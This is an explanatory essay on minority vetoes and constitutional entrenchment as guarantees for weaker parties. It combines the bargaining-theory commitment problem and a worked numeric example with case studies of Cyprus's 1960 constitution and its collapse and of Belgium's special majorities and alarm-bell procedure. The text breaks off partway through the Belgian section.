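# Minority vetoes and constitutional entrenchment as guarantees for weaker parties

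## Why a party that expects to lose power asks for a veto

A minority veto gives a group too small to win a majority vote the right to block certain decisions. Constitutional entrenchment is a related protection that makes a rule harder for later majorities to change than ordinary law, or legally impossible to change. Divided countries from Cyprus in 1960 to Bosnia in 1995 adopted such rules as part of a settlement between communities. The International Monetary Fund's voting rules and some company charters include versions of them.

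The people who ask for these rules often expect to lose votes, and sometimes they will not sign a settlement or stop fighting without them. The main explanation, which comes from the formal study of war, is that even if the stronger side offers good terms now, nobody can hold it to them in ten years' time.

### Kinds of blocking rule

Political scientists speak of a mutual veto when each of the main groups in a country holds a minority veto. An absolute veto blocks a proposal for good, while a suspensive veto delays it and forces the sides to negotiate, though the majority may still get its way when the delay ends. Many vetoes cover only vital interests, which are matters that a group treats as basic to its identity or safety, such as its language or its schools. Somebody then has to decide whether a given bill affects one. Vetoes often accompany power-sharing, meaning rules that give the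 main groups in a divided society seats in government and a say in its decisions.

A group can also hold blocking power that no text describes as a veto. A supermajority rule requires a set share of the votes above one half, such as two thirds or 85%. In a chamber of 150 members where two thirds must agree, any 51 can stop a proposal. Those 51 are a blocking minority, a share of votes just large enough to prevent a supermajority. Under weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, usually based on contribution or use, so one member may be a blocking minority alone. Under an 85% rule, any member with more than 15% of the votes can block a proposal. A golden share in a company similarly lets its holder block specified decisions, whatever the size of the stake.

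An entrenched clause is a legal provision that is harder to change than ordinary law, or that nobody can lawfully change. Entrenchment is a matter of degree, as the American legal scholar Daryl Levinson points out in *Parchment and Politics* (2011). A president alone can revoke an executive order, but repealing a statute takes both houses of Congress, and amending the Constitution takes the much more demanding procedure in Article V. Each state's equal vote in the Senate is the most entrenched of these, because Article V protects it even from amendment unless that state agrees.

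Unamendable clauses are particularly appealing after a war or a dictatorship. *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* (Suteu, 2017) describes how drafters in these settings often declare the fundamentals of a hard-fought deal permanent, such as presidential term limits, the territorial division of power, or the place of religion. A sunset clause, by contrast, is a guarantee that ends on a date or event fixed in advance. It suits parties who can agree on the next few years but not on a permanent arrangement.

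### The commitment problem

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so before it starts there should be some division that would leave each side better off than it can expect to be after fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why leaders who understand this still fail to agree on such a division. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that it has reasons to misstate. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer to war fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it.

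In the model behind this, two states, A and B, divide something anew in each period. A's chance of winning a war is about to rise and then stay high. After that, A will demand a division that B is only just willing to accept, and A cannot bind itself today not to do so. If B's coming decline is large compared with the damage it would suffer in a war, B does better to attack at once. Fearon stresses that the two sides agree about who is stronger, understand each other's motives and would both like to avoid the damage of fighting, and that neither is unusually greedy. He also argues that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, whereas preventive war is commonly explained by the fear of a later attack.

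Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) made the argument more general. To prevent a war now, the side that is weak today but will be strong tomorrow has to make concessions to its rival. It can hand over everything available today, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less in later periods than it could then win by fighting. If today's concession and the credible later ones add up to less than the rival could get from war, the rival fights. This happens only when the shift in power is large and fast relative to what peace saves.

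For patient parties the condition is short. Let *d* be the fraction of the prize that a war destroys and Δ the rise in one side's chance of winning. The other side prefers to fight now if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, a swing of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

A settlement can itself produce the swing. Powell's cases include bargaining over sources of military strength, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. In the model, giving up such assets in small steps need not lead to war, because each step moves the balance only a little. A sudden jump can lead to war, but if the parties are patient, it must be about as large as the condition above requires. A minority that must hand in all its weapons on one day as part of a peace deal is in much the same position as a state that must give up a mountain pass.

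The argument also applies to conflicts inside states. Levinson cites works that trace civil wars to governments' inability to commit to lasting reform or redistribution, including Fearon's 1998 essay on the spread of ethnic conflict. According to *Enforcing Alone*, a paper on ethnic settlements, many researchers think such wars are hard to end by negotiation because a government cannot credibly promise not to crack down. Lake and Rothchild add that fear spreads as political activists build on a group's worries about its safety and memories of past violence magnify them, so people may overestimate the danger.

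### A worked example

Suppose two parties will share a country for four periods, with 100 units of value to divide in each. Today the declining party would have a 50% chance of winning a war, but from the next period on its chance will be 20%. The winner takes everything for the remaining periods, and each side loses 20 units by fighting.

If the declining party fights now, it can expect half of 400, less 20, which is 180. If it waits one period and then fights, it can expect a fifth of 300, less 20, which is 40. The rival knows this, so after today it will concede only 40. Even if the rival hands over all 100 today, the declining party gets only 140 from peace, so it fights.

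War leaves both sides worse off than an even split in every period, giving each 180 instead of 200. But a promise of an even split cannot be relied on here after the first period.

A veto in the settlement lets the declining party block changes to certain laws. As they stand, those laws are worth 30 to the party in each later period, so it can count on 90 after today, compared with 40 without the veto.

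| What happens | Today | Three later periods | Total for the declining party |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fights now | | | 180 |
| Peace without a veto | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Peace, and the rival honours the veto throughout | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Peace, and the rival honours the veto for one period only | 100 | 50 | 150 |

The rival gains by offering the veto, since it keeps 210 that way, compared with 180 from a war. In the next period, though, it could gain 50 by ignoring the veto and holding the declining party to 40 instead of 90. It will comply only if it would lose more than 50 by breaking the veto. The declining party can see this today, so if the rival faces no such loss, the declining party's total goes back to 140 and the war goes ahead despite the veto.

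The figure of 40 depends on Fearon's assumption that the rival, once stronger, will make a demand the declining party can only take or leave. Powell allows the rival to promise more. Fighting in the later periods would be worth 220 to the rival, so it could credibly concede up to 80 before it preferred to fight. Peace would then be worth 180 to the declining party, exactly the value of war. If the declining party's later chance of winning were 19% instead of 20%, it would again choose to fight. Under either assumption, a veto worth 90 is more than the rival would keep conceding voluntarily.

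### What could make a breach expensive

The source of the penalty must still be effective after power shifts. This rules out the most obvious candidate, a threat by the weaker party to return to war, because the 40 already includes that threat.

A guarantor is an outside party that undertakes to enforce the settlement. It can cut off aid or send troops, and its strength does not depend on the local balance of power. But it has to stay, and both sides have to believe that it will. The last row of the table shows why. If the guarantor leaves after one period, the declining party gets 30 under the veto and then, with two periods left and a weak bargaining position, a further 20. That makes 150 in all, and it would have done better to fight at the start. The same arithmetic applies to a sunset clause that runs out while the weaker party still has as much to fear as before. The usual warning against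 relying on guarantors is Cyprus, where three guarantor states backed the Turkish Cypriot vetoes of 1960, which broke down within about three years.

The weaker party may also be able to withdraw its cooperation. If its members pay a large share of the taxes or run the main port, the rival can lose more than 50 if they stop, even without any fighting. This works as long as the rival needs them, but the rival may doubt that they will hold out, because a strike hurts the strikers too.

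Coordinated resistance is a wider version of this. Many people might be willing to refuse orders or protest in the streets if they expect others to do the same, and a written rule helps them agree on what counts as a breach. James Madison, the main designer of the American constitution, thought a list of rights could serve this purpose, as a signal that united the community against its rulers. But he had in mind rulers who defied the majority and would face its combined force. When the majority itself breaks the rule, the signal has to persuade some of its own members to resist.

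Most lawyers think first of courts. A judge can declare the majority's act void, and the majority then gains little from it as long as officials and lenders keep following the ruling. Levinson repeats Matthew Stephenson's question of why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". In 1801 the American Federalists, who had just lost the presidency and Congress, tried to keep some power through the judiciary. Jefferson's Republicans repealed the act that had enlarged the courts, began to impeach Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into giving way.

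### Why the powerful obey paper rules

In the arithmetic above, a promise of 30 a period in cash would do just as well as a veto worth 30 a period. A party must therefore prefer the veto because rules about who decides last longer than promises about what they will decide. Madison thought so. He dismissed rights against the majority as "parchment barriers", which majorities in every state had already broken, and trusted the structure of government instead. Modern social scientists often reason the same way. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for instance, explain the widening of the British franchise in the nineteenth century as a commitment by the elite. Crowds in the street could extract promises of redistribution, but their pressure would end when they went home, while poor people with the vote could keep using it.

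Levinson accepts this logic but points out a gap in it. Such a scheme works only if the people who receive the power to decide want to use it as intended, and if the arrangement that gives them that power survives. A minority veto meets the first condition fairly easily, at least if nobody buys off the group's leaders. The second is harder to meet. If the poor are too weak to defend a programme of redistribution, it is unclear why they would be strong enough to defend the vote. Similarly, a majority that can break a promise can presumably also abolish a veto.

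His first explanation is coordination. Nearly everyone does better by settling disputes through an agreed method than by fighting over each one, and the method is hard to replace, so groups put up with results they dislike. Repeated dealings also help. Parties that expect to alternate in office may leave an independent court alone because each will need it in turn. Parties and pressure groups also put effort into learning a particular system, and they resist changes that would make that knowledge useless. An arrangement can also last because it gives power to people who use it to defend the arrangement, as newly enfranchised voters do not vote to disenfranchise themselves. Finally, people get used to a rule, and after long enough most no longer see it as something they might change.

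Levinson admits that all of this applies to policies as well as procedures, but he thinks procedures have two further advantages. Nobody can be sure what a procedure will produce in future, so today's losers have less reason to attack it. One procedure also settles many questions, so those who lose on one may still accept it for the sake of another. In his example, a university faculty split into hostile camps might never agree on any single appointment, but both camps may defer to an appointments committee because the alternative is permanent deadlock and each expects to get some of the people it wants.

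This is probably less comfort to a minority than to a party that has merely lost an election. The argument from uncertainty works only if today's winners might need the rule themselves one day. Where population or loyalties fix the majority for the foreseeable future, its leaders can predict quite well whose plans the veto will block. The argument from alternation in office fails for the same reason. The veto then depends on the harm renewed conflict would do, and on whatever investment and habit have built up. Since both grow with time, a new veto is weakest in its first years.

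The American courts fit this pattern. The Federalists failed to use the federal courts to protect themselves in 1801, but late in the nineteenth century the Republican Party, with its electoral prospects fading, succeeded in using them to protect its economic policies, according to work by Howard Gillman that Levinson cites. One plausible reason for the difference is that the courts had by then had several more decades to gain users and defenders, though two cases are not enough to confirm this.

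### Entrenchment by law and by fact

Levinson concludes that a formal legal barrier is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a policy hard to reverse. Powerful people may ignore or reinterpret the barrier, and he cites David Law's survey of empirical studies, which found no strong link between formal constitutional rules and what governments do. Some facts are also hard to reverse without any legal barrier.

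Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call the legal kind formal entrenchment and the factual kind functional entrenchment. Their standard example of functional entrenchment is Social Security, the American public pension. Congress can repeal it by ordinary vote, but it survives because it made a very large number of voters dependent on it. Franklin Roosevelt intended this, saying that "no damn politician" would ever be able to scrap it.

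They describe three ways of doing this. A government can pass measures that strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents. It can change who belongs to the political community, for example through immigration rules. Or it can move decisions to a body that is likely to stay friendly. A coalition that wanted lasting limits on carbon emissions could try for a constitutional amendment, but it might do better with tradeable permits, because the firms that owned the permits would lobby to keep the system.

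Besides constitutional guarantees, a weaker party has reason to seek its own schools, its own people in the police and a local tax base. A majority that wants to remove these has to dismiss teachers and officers, who will object. But the stronger side can use the same methods. In 2011 the Republican majority in the Wisconsin legislature sharply restricted collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Levinson and Sachs read this as an attempt to stay in office through labour law. A veto limited to changes in election rules would not have blocked it.

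### What a veto leaves exposed

A veto preserves the status quo, so it is worth only as much as the status quo. In the worked example, the laws in force were worth 30 a period to the declining party. If they had been worth 10, the veto would have secured 30 over the three later periods, less than the 40 the party could get without it, and there would have been a war. A group that already lives under laws it finds intolerable needs new decisions, which its opponents can block under a mutual veto. The group may be able to trade, for instance by holding up a budget until it gets a reform, but only if the majority wants something that requires the minority's consent. The status quo also changes over time. A fixed sum of money loses value with inflation, and a guarantee for a region is worth less to a group as its members move away.

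A veto also works only against acts that need a formal decision. A majority that controls the administration can leave a law unenforced, fill posts with its own people or let the police fail to act, all without a vote. Reinterpreting the constitution can also bypass a veto. As Levinson notes, federal power in the United States and the president's control over foreign affairs both grew without any change to the constitutional text, so a right to block amendments would have stopped neither.

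In the extreme case, force overrides a constitutional guarantee. Article 157 of Ukraine's constitution forbade amendments aimed at ending the country's independence or dividing its territory, but Russia took Crimea in 2014 without any amendment. Suteu calls the crisis a "blunt demonstration" of how little such a principle can do by itself.

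## Cyprus: the Turkish Cypriot vetoes of 1960 and their collapse

Cyprus became independent from Britain in August 1960 with almost every protection described so far, including a veto, separate majorities, reserved posts, unamendable clauses and three foreign guarantors. By the start of 1964 the Turkish Cypriots had left the government, and the Greek Cypriot majority was running the state without them.

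Greek Cypriots made up about 77% of the population and Turkish Cypriots about 18%. Most Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece, and an armed movement called EOKA had fought the British for it since 1955. Turkish Cypriot leaders, backed by Turkey, wanted to partition the island. The Greek and Turkish governments agreed on independence as a compromise in Zurich on 11 February 1959, and Britain and the leaders of the two communities signed the agreement in London eight days later. As one of the judges stressed in *The Attorney-General of the Republic v. Mustafa Ibrahim and Others* (1964), no Cypriot took part at Zurich, and nobody had a chance to amend the text before London. Archbishop Makarios, the Greek Cypriot leader, became president, and Fazıl Küçük, the Turkish Cypriot leader, became vice-president.

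### The guarantees of 1960

Under the *Cyprus Constitution*, the Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president each had an absolute veto over laws and cabinet decisions on foreign affairs, defence or security. The veto covered treaties, the size of the army, arms imports and martial law, but not routine police work or joining alliances to which both Greece and Turkey belonged. They could only return other laws and the budget for reconsideration. The vice-president also chose three of the ten ministers, one of whom had to hold foreign affairs, defence or finance. But the cabinet decided by majority, so the seven Greek Cypriot ministers could outvote the other three.

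The House of Representatives had 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot members. Laws on taxes, municipalities and elections needed a majority within each group, so eight Turkish Cypriots could block a tax that the other 42 members wanted. Turkish Cypriots were also entitled to 30% of civil service posts and 40% of a planned army of 2,000, well above their share of the population. The five largest towns were to have separate Greek and Turkish councils.

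A Greek Cypriot, a Turkish Cypriot and a neutral foreign president sat on the Supreme Constitutional Court. The High Court, which heard ordinary appeals, had two Greek Cypriot judges, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a foreign president with two votes, so neither community's judges had a majority.

The Zurich agreement required that all its points become "basic articles", and Article 182 barred any change to them, even by a unanimous House. Amending other articles required the votes of two thirds of each group in the House. The Turkish Cypriots therefore could not lawfully trade away their veto, even for something they wanted more, whereas an American state can consent to lose its equal vote in the Senate.

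Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed Cyprus's independence and the basic articles of its constitution. Article IV of the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960) required them to consult each other if there was a breach. If they could not agree on joint action, each could act alone with "the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created. A separate treaty of alliance allowed Greece and Turkey to keep small contingents of troops on the island.

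### Three disputes, 1961 to 1963

The first dispute was over the army. In 1961 the cabinet decided to mix the two communities in every unit. Küçük wanted separate companies, arguing that soldiers with different languages and religions could not easily live together. In October he vetoed the plan, the only time he used his absolute veto. Makarios responded by abandoning plans for an army, and both communities continued to build up private armed groups.

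The colonial tax laws remained in force for a limited period after independence. They expired in 1961 because the Turkish Cypriot members refused the extension that the government wanted, partly over other grievances, above all slow progress towards the 30% share of posts. Makarios told officials to keep collecting the taxes. Later that year, the Turkish Cypriot members also blocked a permanent income tax bill.

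Greek Cypriot leaders regarded separate town councils as wasteful and a first step towards partition. Turkish Cypriots replied that the constitution plainly required them. After several short extensions, the existing municipal law expired at the end of 1962. The government then put the towns under appointed boards, using a colonial law meant for villages, while the Turkish Cypriots' communal assembly passed its own law to keep the Turkish councils going. In April 1963 the Supreme Constitutional Court struck down both measures. Its neutral president, the German law professor Ernst Forsthoff, sided with the Greek Cypriot judge against the Turkish Cypriot law and with the Turkish Cypriot judge against the government's order.

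Makarios had already made clear that he would not give way on the councils, whatever the court decided. Forsthoff left on holiday on 26 April and resigned with effect from 31 July. The court could not sit without him. In mid-December the government announced that an Australian judge would replace him and begin sittings on 14 January 1964, but fighting broke out before he could arrive. By the summer of 1964 more than 400 cases were waiting.

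In these disputes, a veto had very little status quo to preserve, because there was no army yet and the tax and municipal laws had expiry dates. A failed vote left a gap in the law, which Makarios filled by decree. A clause keeping old laws in force until both groups agreed on a replacement would have settled the legal position on taxes and town councils, though not on the army. The Turkish Cypriots could block a tax, but they could not make the majority hire Turkish Cypriot officials or set up a council. They therefore blocked taxes to bargain for jobs and councils, which looked like sabotage to many Greek Cypriots.

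### The thirteen points

On 30 November 1963 Makarios sent Küçük thirteen proposed amendments. The table compares the main ones with the 1960 rules and with what the government later did unilaterally.

| Guarantee in 1960 | Makarios's proposal | After the Turkish Cypriots left |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute veto for president and vice-president | Abolish both | Laws took effect without the vice-president |
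| Separate majorities in the House | Abolish them | The House voted taxes by ordinary majority |
| Separate councils in five towns | Unite them | A 1964 law created united councils |
| Courts divided by community | Unite them | A 1964 law merged the top courts and let any judge try any case |
| Fixed shares of posts | Cut them to match population | The shares lapsed in practice |

Other points would have merged the police with the rural gendarmerie and let ordinary law set the size of the forces. The commission that filled civil service posts would have shrunk from ten members to five and decided by simple majority. The whole House would have elected both its presiding officers. The Greek Cypriots' communal assembly would have been abolished, though the Turkish Cypriots could have kept theirs.

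Two proposals did favour the Turkish Cypriots. Under the constitution, the Greek Cypriot head of the House stood in for an absent president. One proposal would have given that role to the vice-president, and the other would have had the Turkish Cypriot vice-president of the House stand in for its head. These gains were small compared with the loss of the veto and the separate majorities.

The most important points also could not be adopted legally, because they altered basic articles, which Article 182 barred from amendment even if every Turkish Cypriot member agreed. Turkey rejected the proposals on 16 December. On 21 December a Greek Cypriot police patrol stopped some Turkish Cypriots in Nicosia, shooting followed, and two Turkish Cypriots died. The fighting spread within days. Over the next eight months it killed several hundred people, more of them Turkish than Greek Cypriots, and about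 25,000 Turkish Cypriots moved into armed enclaves.

### A state without its second community

From the last week of December the vice-president, the Turkish Cypriot ministers and the Turkish Cypriot members of the House took no further part in government. Turkish Cypriot leaders declared in January that the government had lost its legality, but other countries did not agree. On 4 March 1964 the UN Security Council passed a resolution recommending a peacekeeping force and treating "the Government of Cyprus" as responsible for law and order. Makarios's ministers therefore kept the country's UN seat, its embassies and its access to foreign money, and they faced few consequences abroad for breaking the constitution's basic articles.

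The legal justification came from a bail case. In April 1964 government forces caught four Turkish Cypriots with loaded rifles in the Kyrenia mountains. A district judge granted them bail, and the attorney-general appealed to the new Supreme Court, which Law 33 of 1964 had created in July to take over the work of the two top courts. The new court had no foreign president. The House had passed the law without Turkish Cypriot members, the vice-president had not signed it, and the official gazette had printed it only in Greek.

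The defence lawyer, Berberoglou, objected that the court did not legally exist. The attorney-general answered that a court which did not exist could hardly rule on the question. The judges found this attractive as logic but went on to consider the objection, and they accepted that Law 33 did not fit the text of the constitution. What saved it, in their view, was the doctrine of necessity, an unwritten exception that lets a government depart from the law in an emergency to preserve something essential. Judge Josephides, drawing on French, Greek and Italian law, set four conditions, as the Cyprus Law Reports record:

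- there must be an imperative necessity or exceptional circumstances;
- no other remedy must be available;
- the measure must be proportionate to the need;
- it must last only as long as the emergency.

The case for a temporary law covering the two top courts was fairly strong. The High Court's Canadian president had resigned at the end of May, so the country had no working court of appeal. The constitution required the president and vice-president of the Republic to appoint a successor together, but they were no longer cooperating. Berberoglou conceded that such a law might have been justified.

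He objected to the rest of Law 33, particularly the section that let a judge from either community try anyone. Turkish Cypriot district judges had begun returning to work in June, before the law passed, but the court replied that they might stop again. Publishing the law only in Greek was even harder to excuse, since thousands of Turkish Cypriots lived in government areas and Berberoglou had said he would have helped with a translation. Judge Vassiliades accepted the lack of a Turkish text only "with great difficulty".

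Judge Triantafyllides went further than his colleagues and argued that the constitution's entrenchment was a reason to apply it less strictly. Foreign governments had written the basic articles, and no Cypriot assembly had ratified them. Since nobody could amend them either, he reasoned, they could never come to express the will of the people. He concluded that the less a constitution came from the people's own choice, the freer the legislature should be to act in an emergency. His argument turned entrenchment, the Turkish Cypriots' strongest legal protection, into a reason for courts to read the constitution loosely. But the House passed Law 33 without the Turkish Cypriots, who were part of the people whose will he invoked.

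All three judges who heard the appeal were Greek Cypriots. The new Supreme Court as a whole had three Greek Cypriots and two Turkish Cypriots, and one of the Turkish Cypriots presided. Josephides took the court's makeup as evidence that the law was not meant to strip the minority of its safeguards. However, the court no longer included the foreign judge who had held the balance. Although created for an emergency, it lasted until 2023, when the House split it into two again, with no neutral president and no Turkish Cypriot judges.

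### An unworkable constitution or a planned takeover

Greek Cypriots have usually said that outsiders imposed a constitution that could not work. The UN mediator Galo Plaza gave them some support in 1965, and the Government of Cyprus still quotes his description of the 1959 arrangement as "a constitutional oddity" in *The Cyprus Question*. The claim that outsiders imposed the constitution is largely right, although Makarios signed in London and won the presidency in December 1959 against an opponent who criticised the agreements. The claim that it could not work is more doubtful. The vice-president used his absolute veto once in three years, and the constitutional court was still deciding cases in April 1963. The court had just given both sides a reason to negotiate over the town councils when Makarios chose not to accept the result.

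In the Turkish Cypriot account, the majority never meant to keep the bargain and planned to remove the safeguards. The main evidence is the Akritas plan, a secret document from the circle of the Greek Cypriot interior minister, which a Greek Cypriot newspaper published in 1966. It described how to persuade the world that the constitution was unreasonable, amend it, and get rid of the Treaty of Guarantee to open the way to union with Greece. If Turkish Cypriots resisted by force, Greek Cypriot fighters were to crush them before anyone could intervene. The thirteen points fit the plan's opening steps well. Still, nobody has shown that Makarios adopted the plan as a timetable, and Turkish Cypriot leaders had armed men and contingency plans of their own.

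The Turkish Cypriots' reasons for leaving their posts matter a great deal. Many had good reason to fear going to work in Greek Cypriot districts, but some faced pressure from their own side. Josephides described a Turkish Cypriot judge in Famagusta who accepted the security arrangements for a murder hearing and promised to attend, then stayed away. Josephides concluded that members of the judge's own community had stopped him. None of the three judges ruled on who was responsible for the fighting, and the four conditions for necessity do not exclude a government that helped cause the emergency it relies on.

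The order of events supports the Turkish Cypriot account on one point. Makarios proposed abolishing the veto and the separate majorities three weeks before the violence, so the emergency cannot have been his reason for wanting to abolish them. In July 1965, Turkish Cypriot members asked through the UN to return to the House, and its Greek Cypriot president told them they would have to accept that the separate majorities no longer applied. Since they were asking to return, their absence could no longer justify keeping the rule suspended. This does not prove that Makarios planned the fighting, but it suggests that his government used the crisis to get most of the changes it had previously sought without success.

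### What the guarantors did

Turkish military aircraft flew over Nicosia on 25 December 1963, and Turkey's contingent left its camp and took up positions outside the city. Britain, Greece and Turkey then formed a joint force under British command, which patrolled a neutral zone between the two sides from the end of the month. A conference in London failed in January, and a UN force took over in March. In June Turkey prepared to invade, but US President Lyndon Johnson warned that NATO might not defend Turkey if the Soviet Union responded. In August Turkish aircraft bombed Greek Cypriot positions and villages in the north-west, after an attack on a Turkish Cypriot enclave there. These actions limited the fighting and probably saved some enclaves, but they did not restore the vice-president's veto or the separate majorities.

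On 15 July 1974 the military government in Greece, itself a guarantor, overthrew Makarios with the help of Greek officers on the island. Britain refused to join Turkey in a military response, and Turkish troops landed alone on 20 July. *UN chief to host Cypriot leaders in New York*, in the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News, describes this as a guarantor acting to protect Turkish Cypriots. That reasonably describes the first landing, though lawyers dispute whether Article IV allowed force at all. It does not fit Turkey's later actions. The coup collapsed within days, yet in mid-August Turkey launched a second offensive and took more than a third of the island. Well over 150,000 Greek Cypriots fled south or had to leave their homes. Turkey did not restore the 1960 constitution, the only purpose for which the treaty let it act alone. In 1983 the Turkish Cypriots declared their own state,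 which only Turkey recognises.

Military intervention was also a poor way to enforce rules about town councils and tax votes. Cyprus had no one like Bosnia's later international overseer, who could impose a law without sending an army. Two of the three guarantors, Greece and Turkey, were patrons of the rival communities, and Britain, the third, was unwilling to fight either country.

### Political equality in the current talks

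The two sides have accepted since the late 1970s that a settlement should be a federation of two zones. In 2004 Turkish Cypriots voted for a UN plan for such a federation, and Greek Cypriots voted against it. Further talks in Switzerland collapsed in 2017.

Under the heading of political equality, Turkish Cypriots now demand a presidency that rotates between the communities and a rule that federal cabinet decisions need at least one Turkish Cypriot vote. The voting rule would create a weaker veto than the one Küçük held, because a single Turkish Cypriot minister could let a decision through against the wishes of the Turkish Cypriot leader, but it could cover far more subjects. Greek Cypriot critics fear a return to the deadlocks of 1961. In 2017 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested requiring such a vote only where a community's vital interests were at stake, with a procedure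 for breaking deadlocks.

A rotating presidency dominated the public argument in the autumn of 2026. An aide to Tufan Erhürman, the Turkish Cypriot leader, called it indispensable, according to Cyprus Mail's *Rotating presidency ‘an indispensable component of political equality’* (2026). President Nikos Christodoulides accused Erhürman of setting preconditions. On 22 October, Erhürman said the UN envoy had told him that the Greek Cypriot side accepted rotation. He said he had asked Christodoulides to confirm this but had received no reply, as Politis reported in *Έρχιουρμαν* (2026).

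The two men met on 9 November and agreed to open two new crossing points. Christodoulides also handed over written proposals, according to Politis' *Πρόεδρος Χριστοδουλίδης* (2026). Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December, has invited both leaders to New York for 10 December, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Full negotiations had not resumed by early December, and the requirement for a Turkish Cypriot vote was still only a proposal.

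## Belgium: special majorities and the alarm bell between language groups

Belgium wrote guarantees for its language groups into its constitution in 1970, and they still operate. They did not end a war, and no foreign state guaranteed them. The French speakers who asked for them had dominated the country for most of its history and could see that this was ending.

### The bargain of 1970

When Belgium became independent in 1830, French was the language of government, the higher courts and secondary schools, even in Flanders, the northern half of the country, where most people spoke Dutch. Dutch speakers were already more numerous, and they gradually won more seats in parliament as more people gained the right to vote. After the Second World War, the economic balance also shifted towards Flanders, which attracted new industry while the coal and steel industries that Wallonia, the French-speaking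 south, had depended on declined. Kelleher (2005), in *Minority Veto Rights in Power Sharing Systems*, put the Flemish at about 58% of the population and the Walloons at about 31%. Most of the rest live in Brussels, which lies inside Flanders but is mainly French-speaking.

In 1963 parliament divided the country into language regions. Five years later a government fell over Flemish demands that the French-speaking half of the University of Leuven leave Flanders. Flemish parties also wanted control of their own cultural policy, which required a constitutional amendment and therefore two thirds of the votes in parliament. They needed French speakers' votes to reach that majority, and the French speakers agreed in return for guarantees against being outvoted later.

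Dutch speakers received similar protection in Brussels, where they were the minority. A new council for the capital and its suburbs had an executive with equal numbers from each language group, apart from its chair, and the council's Dutch speakers got their own alarm bell. When Brussels became a full region in 1989, its government kept the equal split of ministers.

Each group was now a majority in either the country or Brussels and a protected minority in the other. If Flemish parties overrode French speakers nationally, they could expect the same treatment in Brussels. This gives both sides a reason to comply without outside enforcement. The exchange is uneven, though, because control of a national government is worth more than a share in running one city. Cyprus had no such exchange because Turkish Cypriots controlled nothing comparable that Greek Cypriots needed.

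### Equal numbers of ministers

Article 99 of the constitution limits the cabinet to 15 ministers and requires as many French speakers as Dutch speakers, with the possible exception of the prime minister. The cabinet decides by consensus, so the Dutch-speaking ministers, unlike the seven Greek Cypriot ministers in Cyprus, cannot outvote their colleagues.

The rule applies only to the ministers' languages, not to how many voters their parties represent. From 2014 to 2018 all the French-speaking ministers came from one party, the liberal MR, which held 20 of the 63 French-speaking seats in the House of Representatives. Most French-speaking voters had chosen parties that were in opposition.

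### Special-majority laws

Belgium requires a special majority on some subjects, such as the boundaries of the language regions and the powers of regional governments. Under Article 4, as translated in the Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)* (2025), a majority of each language group's members must be present in each house, a majority of the votes cast in each group must be in favour, and the votes in favour must make up at least two thirds of all votes cast.

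The House has 150 members. Suppose that 90 are Dutch speakers and 60 are French speakers, which is close to the real division, and that all of them vote on a bill to move several towns from one language region to another.

| | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch-speaking group | 85 | 5 | 46 |
| French-speaking group | 28 | 32 | 31 |
| Both groups together | 113 | 37 | 100 |

The bill fails by three French-speaking votes even though three quarters of the House supports it. Thirty French-speaking members, a fifth of the House, can block it by voting against it or by staying away, because only 30 of the group's 60 members would then be present, short of a majority. A walkout by either Belgian language group stops a special-majority law, whereas the Cypriot House passed laws after its Turkish members left.

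The same 113 votes would be enough to amend the constitution, because Article 195 requires a two-thirds majority in each house but no majority within each language group. The articles that guarantee equal numbers of ministers and the alarm bell are therefore easier to change, in this respect, than the boundary between two language regions. French speakers can block an amendment if they vote together, but if ten of them joined a united Dutch-speaking group, it would pass. The timetable gives some protection, since parliament must first declare which articles are open to amendment, and an election must follow before anyone can vote on the new text.

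### How the alarm bell works

The alarm bell procedure in Article 54 covers ordinary bills but not budgets or bills that already need a special majority. Three quarters of a language group in either house must sign a reasoned motion stating that a bill would "gravely damage relations between the Communities". With the House membership given above, that means 45 French speakers or 68 Dutch speakers. The house then suspends the bill and sends the motion to the cabinet, which has 30 days to give a reasoned opinion and may suggest amendments. After that, the house can pass the bill by ordinary majority, and the same group cannot use the procedure again on the same bill.

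Article 43 creates only a Dutch and a French language group, so Belgium's small German-speaking community cannot trigger the alarm bell procedure on its own. Haymond (2020), in *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures*, nevertheless credits all three official communities with this right.

The alarm bell is a suspensive veto, or in Kelleher's term a "soft veto". It helps the minority mainly by moving the dispute from a chamber where Dutch speakers have most of the seats to a cabinet where they have half. If the French-speaking ministers do not accept the bill, their Dutch-speaking colleagues must compromise, drop it or risk losing the coalition.

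The threshold also gives governing parties considerable control over the alarm bell. Between 2014 and 2018, the French-speaking opposition had 43 of the 48 signatures it would have needed in the House. To use the procedure, it would have needed at least five members of the MR, the only French-speaking party in government, to sign against their own coalition.

### The uses of 1985 and 2010

By the usual count, the language groups have used the alarm bell twice in more than half a century. French speakers used it in 1985 against a bill on university education in the Flemish province of Limburg. The dispute did not break up the coalition, and the same four parties governed together again after that year's election.

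The second use came after a much longer quarrel over Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde, an electoral district that joined the capital to 35 surrounding Flemish municipalities. French-speaking parties in Brussels could collect votes from French speakers in the Flemish suburbs, and Flemish parties wanted to split the district. According to Gál's *Rectifying and Reinforcing* (2021), the Belgian constitutional court has generally left the power-sharing settlement alone. In 2003, however, it ruled that parliament could not keep this district as it was while constituencies elsewhere followed provincial boundaries.

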